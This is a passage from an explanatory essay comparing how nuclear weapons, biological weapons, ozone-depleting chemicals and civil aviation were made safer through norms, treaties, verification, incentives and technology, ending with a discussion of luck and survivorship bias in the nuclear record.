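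The United States and the Soviet Union disagreed about the order of the steps. The United States proposed to keep its bombs until the controls were working. The Soviet delegate replied a few days later that countries should ban and destroy the weapons first and settle the controls later. Under the American plan, the Soviet Union would have opened its territory and given up its own secret project while its rival was still armed. Under the Soviet plan, the United States would have disarmed without being able to check what happened inside the Soviet Union. Even a less brutal government than Stalin's would have had reason to hesitate. Zaidi and Dafoe conclude in *International Control of Powerful Technology* (2021) that radical plans for control can win wide support when a technology is dangerous enough, but that the support may be shallow or cynical.

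A new technology, satellite photography, later eased the problem of trust. American satellites photographed Soviet territory without permission from 1960. In 1972 the two countries signed their first treaties on long-range missiles and missile defences, relying on satellites to count the launchers. Soviet leaders did not accept regular inspections on their soil until the late 1980s.

Stopping other countries from building nuclear bombs was easier because the material is scarce. The Manhattan Project spent more than four fifths of its budget on the plants that produced uranium and plutonium, and about 4 percent on Los Alamos, where scientists designed the weapons. This spending suggests that the difficulty of producing the material limited bomb builders. Plants of that size are hard to hide, and inspectors can measure what they produce.

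The Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT), in force since 1970, makes use of this scarcity. Countries without nuclear weapons promise not to acquire them and agree to let inspectors check their nuclear material. In return, they get help with civilian nuclear energy, and the five recognised nuclear-weapon states promise to negotiate disarmament. In 1963 President Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 countries might have the bomb in the 1970s, but only nine have it today.

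The treaty is only part of the reason more countries did not build a bomb. Governments that did not want one were the readiest to sign, and American promises of protection gave Japan and West Germany less reason to build one. The treaty also failed to stop Iraq from working on a bomb at undeclared sites in the 1980s, while inspectors visited the declared ones. Many governments have since accepted wider inspections. North Korea left the treaty in 2003 and tested a bomb three years later, which suggests that the rules work better on countries that want to remain in the treaty.

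### Deterrence or a taboo?

Nobody has used a nuclear weapon in war since August 1945. Fear of retaliation explains much of this, but probably not the early years. The United States did not use the bomb in the Korean War of 1950 to 1953, when Soviet forces had little ability to strike American cities in return. The political scientist Nina Tannenwald argues in *The Nuclear Taboo* (2007) that a moral norm was already restraining American leaders and grew stronger over time. Practical concerns also played a part, including a shortage of suitable targets and the objections of allies.

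Voters may not hold the norm very strongly. Scott Sagan, a political scientist at Stanford, and Benjamin Valentino published a survey in 2017 about an imagined war with Iran. Nearly 60 percent of the Americans surveyed approved of a nuclear strike that would kill two million civilians to save 20,000 American soldiers. People may answer a survey less carefully than a president would decide, but relying on public opinion to stop a leader who wanted to use the bomb would be risky.

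Nuclear weapons had already gone unused for years before the norm against using them was well established. In 1955 President Eisenhower said publicly that he saw no reason not to use them against military targets like any other weapon. The decades without nuclear war may therefore have strengthened the norm as much as the norm helped prevent nuclear war, and the order of events does not show which effect was larger.

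### When safety measures cause accidents

Deterrence and moral norms affect deliberate decisions, but a nuclear war could also start by mistake. In *The Limits of Safety* (1993), Sagan used formerly classified archives to compare two theories of accidents. According to high reliability theory, an organisation can run a hazardous technology almost without accidents if its leaders put safety first, train people well, add backups and learn from mistakes. According to the sociologist Charles Perrow's normal accident theory, serious accidents are bound to happen eventually in systems that are both very complex and so tightly linked that one failure quickly leads to others.

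Sagan had expected American nuclear forces to support the more hopeful theory, since they had money, discipline and strong reasons to be careful. Instead, he found many near-accidents. His conference paper *Limits of safety* gives three reasons. Backup devices often share hidden faults, so they fail together. When one part of the system fails, others fail soon after. People also protect their own unit's interests, which limits what anyone learns from an accident.

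During the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962, a guard at an air base in Duluth, Minnesota, shot at a figure climbing the fence, probably a bear, and set off the sabotage alarm. At another base, in Wisconsin, faulty wiring rang the wrong bell, which was the signal for interceptors with nuclear weapons to take off. An officer drove onto the runway to stop them. The aircraft would not have been ordered to take off without the alarm system, and no plan called for the officer to stop them this way.

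A 1968 crash in Greenland shows how a backup can add to the danger. American bombers circled over the early warning radar at Thule so that, if commanders lost contact with the base, they could ask the crew whether the Soviet Union had attacked it or a cable had failed. One of these bombers caught fire and crashed a few miles away with four hydrogen bombs on board. If it had hit the base, commanders might have lost contact with both the radar and the bomber at once, as they would have expected in a real attack.

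The air force then stopped its routine flights with nuclear bombs. Of the 32 serious accidents with American nuclear weapons that the Pentagon lists between 1950 and 1980, only two came after the Thule crash. In one of the earlier accidents, a bomb fell on Mars Bluff, South Carolina, in 1958 when, according to *Nuclear accidents* (2018), a crew member accidentally pulled the emergency release handle. The fall in accidents after 1968 is good evidence that the rule worked, because the crews did not suddenly become more careful. But missiles were also replacing bombers, so technology explains part of the fall. A rule that removed a dangerous activity worked much better than backups that made the activity more complicated, so Sagan's findings do not mean that safety rules are useless.

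### One officer's judgement

On 26 September 1983 Soviet satellites signalled that the United States had launched a missile, and then four more. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, had to tell his superiors whether the warning was real. He reported a false alarm because he thought a real attack was unlikely to start with five missiles, he knew the system was new, and ground radar showed nothing. Investigators later concluded that the satellites had registered sunlight reflected from high clouds as rocket flames.

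This is the best-known case for the importance of individual maturity. Petrov needed judgement and nerve more than kindness, and his engineering training helped because he understood how the system could fail. But he could not have launched anything himself. His superiors would have had to believe the warning, and Soviet leaders would have had to order an attack, so how close the world came to war remains uncertain.

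A system that needs an officer like Petrov on every shift is dangerous even if most officers would choose as he did. If four out of five would, the chance that all of them would choose correctly in five such alarms, each with a different officer on duty, is 0.8⁵, or about one in three. Better satellites would reduce the number of false alarms, and a rule against launching on a warning alone would reduce the harm from a wrong decision. Either change would protect people even if the officer on duty had poor judgement.

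### Arms control in 2026

The United States and the Soviet Union had about 70,000 nuclear warheads between them at the peak in 1986, and the whole world has about 12,000 now. The cuts began after Mikhail Gorbachev came to power and relations improved, while the physics of the bomb stayed the same. A change in the attitudes of a few leaders therefore came first, and the treaties that followed made the cuts easier to check. Leaders' attitudes still matter, but they are now working against cuts.

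New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian long-range nuclear weapons, ended in February 2026. The Arms Control Association's *A New Start, or More False Promises on Nuclear Disarmament?* (2026) reports that President Trump turned down a Russian offer to keep to the treaty's main limits, and that his government asked for a wider agreement that would include China. No negotiations had begun by December. In May, a conference to review the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) became the third in a row to end without an agreed text, according to the United Nations' *Review Conference Ends without Consensus Outcome amid Rising Nuclear Risks*. The conference's president called this failure "disastrous for this regime", according to the Arms Control Association's *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes* (2026).

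On 19 November the leaders of the United States, Russia and China met in Shenzhen, declared that a nuclear war must never be fought and promised a dialogue on nuclear risks. The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026) reported that they set no timetable and announced no arms control talks, and that Putin said the statement would not force any country to comply. The three countries have taken part in a similar dialogue with Britain and France since 2010, but the Arms Control Association sees no tangible arms control results from it. All these governments say they do not want a nuclear war, but they lack an agreement that each would trust the others to keep.

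### Biological weapons

In November 1969 President Nixon announced that the United States would give up biological weapons, which Joy later called a "shining example" of relinquishment. The decision was partly due to moral revulsion and to scientists such as the biologist Matthew Meselson, who had argued against the weapons for years. But Nixon's advisers also had selfish reasons. The United States could already deter an attack with nuclear weapons. Germs act slowly, depend on the wind and may infect the side that uses them. And if American researchers made such weapons cheap and reliable, poorer countries could copy them more easily.

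The Biological Weapons Convention opened for signature in 1972 and came into force in 1975. It bans the development, production and stockpiling of biological weapons, but it has no inspectors. A country that suspects another can complain to the Security Council, where the accused may have a veto.

The Soviet Union signed the convention and then greatly expanded its secret programme. In the early 1970s it founded Biopreparat, a network of supposedly civilian institutes, and the whole programme eventually employed tens of thousands of people. Ken Alibek, Biopreparat's former deputy director, wrote after he left for the United States that he and his colleagues had never believed Nixon. They assumed that the Americans had only hidden their work better. Because they had no way to check, the American renunciation could not reassure them.

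In April 1979 anthrax spores escaped from a military laboratory in the city of Sverdlovsk and killed more than sixty people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. Meselson and other scientists could not investigate on site until the 1990s, after the Soviet Union collapsed. They found that most victims had lived or worked in a narrow strip downwind of the laboratory. A treaty with inspectors might not have prevented the leak, but it would have made it harder to maintain the cover story for thirteen years.

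The Chemical Weapons Convention, which opened for signature in 1993, has an inspectorate, while the older Biological Weapons Convention does not. Many of the same governments signed both treaties, so a difference in values does not explain why only the later one has inspectors. By 2023 they had confirmed the destruction of all declared chemical stockpiles, more than 70,000 tonnes. The convention did not stop Syria from using chemical weapons after it joined, but it did verify the destruction of declared stockpiles, which the older treaty has no means of doing.

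Technology accounts for part of the difference. Armies store chemical weapons by the tonne, but a few living cells are enough to regrow a destroyed stock of germs. A bacterium that divides every half hour has about a trillion descendants after twenty hours. The same fermentation tanks can make vaccines or weapons, so an inspector has to judge what the staff intend. Verification is therefore likely to be weaker for biological weapons than for nuclear weapons, even if every government wants it.

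Governments have not agreed on a binding protocol for inspections under the Biological Weapons Convention. Talks began in the 1990s and collapsed in 2001, when the United States rejected the draft, arguing that inspections would miss cheats and expose commercial and military secrets. A new working group has met since the convention's last review in 2022. CBW Events' *The Ninth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026), a daily account of the group's August session, reports that by the end delegates had agreed on 93.5 percent of the draft report, either formally or in informal meetings.

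That figure overstates how certain the outcome is. The group decides by consensus, and if the whole text fails, no country is bound by the paragraphs it agreed to. Iran and Russia had raised objections in recent sessions, and the United States questioned whether any verification arrangements should be legally binding. The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *Biological Risks Are Growing. The BWC is Working to Keep Up* (2026) reports that countries also still disagree about transfers of biological materials and equipment. Some want easier access for peaceful work, and others want to keep the right to refuse transfers. The last five days of negotiation are due to start on 7 December.

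Even if states agreed to the whole draft, it would not provide for inspectors. It would set up one body to review scientific developments and another to organise cooperation, and it provides for further talks on verification. Leonardo Bencini, who presided over the 2022 review, warned in August that without an agreement the whole process "risks imploding".

Yet very few countries seem to have sought these weapons, and none has used them on a large scale since the convention came into force. CBW Events gives the convention a major part of the credit. A widely shared norm makes it hard for a government to admit to such a programme, but the Soviet case shows that it does not always stop a secret one. The weapons' poor military value probably explains much of the restraint, so new technology that makes them easier to control would be a reason for concern.

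### Ozone-destroying chemicals

CFCs were cheap, non-flammable and non-toxic, so companies used them in refrigerators, foam and spray cans. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that CFCs would break down high in the atmosphere and destroy ozone, which protects living things from ultraviolet light. Many American consumers stopped buying the spray cans, and the government banned most of them in 1978. Moral concern and foresight had an early effect, but mainly in a few rich countries and on a use that was easy to give up.

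Work on CFC substitutes depended largely on the prospect of regulation. DuPont, the largest CFC producer, stopped most of its research on alternatives around 1980, when new rules seemed unlikely. It resumed in 1986, when an international agreement began to look possible, although the chemistry had become no easier. Scientists had reported a hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica in 1985, and governments signed the Montreal Protocol in September 1987. The protocol required rich countries to halve their use of CFCs, and later amendments required a complete phase-out. Technology was essential, but the prospect of regulation gave companies the incentive to develop it.

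The economist Scott Barrett explains in *Environment and Statecraft* (2003) why governments found it in their interest to join. An official American estimate put the long-term cost of controls to the United States at $21 billion. It put the benefits, mostly from fewer skin cancer deaths, at about $1,400 billion if the country acted alone and almost $3,600 billion if others acted too. The controls were therefore worthwhile for the United States even without counting the benefits to other countries.

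Poorer countries expected to gain less, and any country could hope to be protected while others paid. The protocol dealt with this by limiting trade with non-members, both in CFCs and in some products containing them. Barrett points out that the threat was believable, because without the limits members' factories would have lost business to non-members or moved abroad.

An invented example shows how this changes the incentive as membership grows. Suppose that a country saves 10 by staying outside, but would lose 20 if it could not trade in these goods with anyone. If a share *k* of its trading partners are members, joining pays when

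20*k* > 10

or once more than half of them have joined. If the members also offer a payment of 4, joining pays when 20*k* + 4 > 10, so the share needed falls to 30 percent. After that each new member gives the next country a stronger reason to follow. The actual payments came through a fund that governments set up in 1990. Rich countries pledged 160 million dollars for the first three years and another 80 million if China and India joined, which both soon did. Every country in the world has now ratified the protocol.

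Atmospheric measurements also help expose cheating. In 2018 scientists reported that emissions of one banned gas, CFC-11, were rising again, and researchers soon used measurements from neighbouring countries to trace much of the increase to eastern China. The emissions fell after the discovery. Air monitors cannot detect a secret germ laboratory, at least until something leaks.

Recovery is slow because the old chemicals stay in the air for decades. According to the World Meteorological Organization's *Small and short-lived 2025 ozone hole confirms long-term recovery trend*, their level over Antarctica has fallen by about a third since 2000, relative to the level before the ozone hole appeared. A 2022 scientific assessment projected that ozone would return to its 1980 level by about 2066 over Antarctica, 2045 over the Arctic and 2040 elsewhere if countries keep to their present policies.

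The size of the ozone hole in a single year can be a poor guide to the long-term trend. WMO (2026) reports that the 2025 hole was one of the smallest in recent decades, with a maximum ozone loss more than 25 percent below the 1990 to 2010 average. The 2026 hole was the seventh largest in 48 years. NOAA (2026), the American atmospheric agency, attributes this to an unusually strong ring of winds around the South Pole. If ozone-depleting chemicals had still been at their 2000 levels, the hole would have been one to two million square miles larger.

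Many of the substitutes are powerful greenhouse gases. A 2016 amendment, signed in Kigali, now requires countries to cut them as well, and WMO counts 164 parties to it. Governments could reuse the protocol's meetings, fund and trade rules, so they didn't have to build a new institution.

### Civil aviation

Flying became much safer within the working life of one generation of pilots. In *Airline safety* (2024), Arnold Barnett and Jan Reig Torra of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology calculated the worldwide risk for passengers on scheduled flights.

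| Period | Passengers who boarded for each death |
|---|---|
| 1968–77 | 350,000 |
| 1978–87 | 750,000 |
| 1988–97 | 1.3 million |
| 1998–2007 | 2.7 million |
| 2008–17 | 7.9 million |
| 2018–22 | 13.7 million |

The risk fell almost fortyfold overall, and by about half or more in most of these decades. There is no evidence that pilots or airline managers became that much more conscientious. Better machines and better rules are two other explanations, but their effects are hard to separate because the same crash often led to both.

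On 1 December 1974 a TWA airliner descended too early on its way to an airport near Washington and hit a mountain, killing all 92 people on board. The pilots had misunderstood an ambiguous instruction. Six weeks earlier a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake in the same place and narrowly missed the ground. United warned its own pilots, but the warning never reached TWA.

The American regulator soon required large airliners to carry an alarm that sounds when the plane is too close to the ground. An engineer, Donald Bateman, had developed it years before, and some airlines already used it, but it took a rule to put it in every large airliner. Crashes in which crews flew planes into the ground, long one of the main causes of airline deaths, became much rarer afterwards.

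The crash also led to a reporting system that addresses the other problem, the warning that was not passed on. Since 1976 American pilots and controllers have been able to report mistakes to NASA, which removes their names before sharing the lessons. If someone breaks a rule by accident and reports it within ten days, the regulator normally imposes no penalty. NASA cannot punish anyone, so people have less reason to hide what happened. The system needs honest staff, but it requires far less of them than an oath like Joy's, under which a scientist would risk a career by speaking up.

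International rules on accident investigation follow the same idea. Their stated purpose is to prevent accidents, not to assign blame. After two Comets, the first type of jet airliner, broke up in the air in 1954, British investigators put a whole fuselage into a water tank and changed the pressure repeatedly until the metal cracked. They published their findings on metal fatigue, and rival manufacturers used them. In 1974 Congress made the American investigators fully independent of the transport department so that they could criticise the regulator too.

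Liability seems to have mattered less in aviation than Joy's proposals for insurance might suggest. For decades a treaty limited what airlines had to pay for a death on an international flight, at first to about $8,300, yet these flights became safer. This evidence is limited because manufacturers and domestic airlines could face much larger claims, and any airline loses customers after a crash. Aviation still shows that large legal damages are not always necessary for safety to improve.

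Comparing countries helps to separate the effect of rules from the effect of the aircraft themselves. Barnett and Reig Torra found that in 2018–22 the risk was more than thirty times as high in the least safe group of countries as in the safest. Airlines in both groups fly Boeings and Airbuses. Poorer airlines may fly older aircraft from worse airports, but much of the gap probably comes from maintenance, training and supervision.

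Good institutions can also decay. Two new Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people, after a flight-control program repeatedly pushed their noses down. Incentives and supervision had already worsened before the crashes. Boeing had been competing with Airbus to sell a plane that would need little new pilot training, and the regulator had left much of the safety approval to Boeing's own employees.

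Aviation protects people much better from mistakes than from malice. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, governments required stronger cockpit doors to keep out hijackers. In 2015 a Germanwings co-pilot used such a door to lock out his captain and flew the aircraft into a mountain, killing all 150 people on board. Like the nuclear backups Sagan described, the door protected against one danger but made another more likely. The industry could survive its failures and learn from them because one person in a cockpit can kill hundreds of people but not billions.

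### What the four have in common

The table sets the changes side by side.

| Technology | Values | Rules and incentives | Technology | What came before the change in safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons | A stronger norm against use | Deterrence, inspections, an end to armed patrols | Scarce material, satellites | Non-use began before most of the rules; fewer accidents followed the end of the patrols |
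| Biological weapons | A wide norm against them | A ban without inspectors | Production became easier | The American renunciation came before the ban; the secret Soviet expansion came after it |
| Ozone-destroying chemicals | Early concern in a few rich countries | Deadlines, trade limits, payments | Substitutes | Expected rules brought the substitutes, and the chemicals then declined |
| Civil aviation | Little sign of a general change | Independent investigation, protected reporting | Jets, warning devices | Crashes led to new rules, which spread new devices |

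Rules were most effective where others could see violations and those bound by the rules benefited from complying. CFCs can be detected in the air, crashed aircraft leave wreckage, and satellites can spot uranium plants but not a small laboratory. How visible a violation is depends partly on the technology, and it limits what inspectors can achieve, whatever their powers.

Values mattered most at particular moments. In three of the four histories, a few unusually thoughtful people did something the existing rules did not require. Molina and Rowland spoke up while the industry was attacking their work, Meselson pressed the government for years, and Petrov trusted his own judgement over a machine. The average person did not have to improve first in any of these histories, but without people like these, some of the rules might have come later or not at all.

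The factors also seem to combine differently from case to case. For ozone, the treaty and the substitute chemicals each made the other more valuable, because complying would have been very costly without substitutes, and they would have stayed in the laboratory if there had been no treaty. An airliner's safeguards are closer to independent, since a trained crew, a warning device and an air traffic controller can each catch a mistake. For biological weapons, the weakest point seems to be verification, which governments have also found hardest to strengthen.

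### Luck and the missing cases

These four histories are a biased sample because we can only study technologies that civilisation has survived. Writers also tend to choose success stories such as the Montreal Protocol. Leaded petrol is a less flattering example. Doctors warned against it in the 1920s and there were other ways to improve fuel, but it was still sold somewhere in the world until 2021.

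For nuclear war, the danger of drawing the wrong lesson is serious. The world has gone 81 years without one since Nagasaki. If the chance of nuclear war were *p* each year, the chance of such a record would be

(1 − *p*)⁸¹

That is 92 percent if *p* is one in a thousand, 44 percent if it is one in a hundred, and still 19 percent if it is one in fifty. The record makes a yearly risk above 4 percent unlikely, but we cannot tell from it whether the world has been fairly safe or moderately lucky.

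The record is weaker still as evidence about wars that would kill everyone, because anyone alive to examine it would see 81 years without such a war whether the risk had been high or low. But most nuclear wars would leave people alive in some countries, so the absence of these smaller wars is some evidence about how likely they were.

Near-accidents avoid part of the problem because people survive to count them. But each one can be read as evidence that the safeguards worked or that they almost failed. It helps to ask what stopped the chain of events. A planned check that catches a fault counts somewhat in the system's favor, but an officer having to drive onto a runway counts much less, because the next officer may not have a car nearby.

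If luck explains much of the nuclear record, then deterrence, the norm against use and the wisdom of leaders all deserve less credit than they usually get. The comparisons of smaller accidents are more reliable, because people survive to count crashed bombers and airliners before and after a rule changes. They can also measure CFCs in the air both when controls are working and when they aren't. But in all these cases people had a chance to correct their mistakes, so success is weak evidence about a technology that allows no correction.
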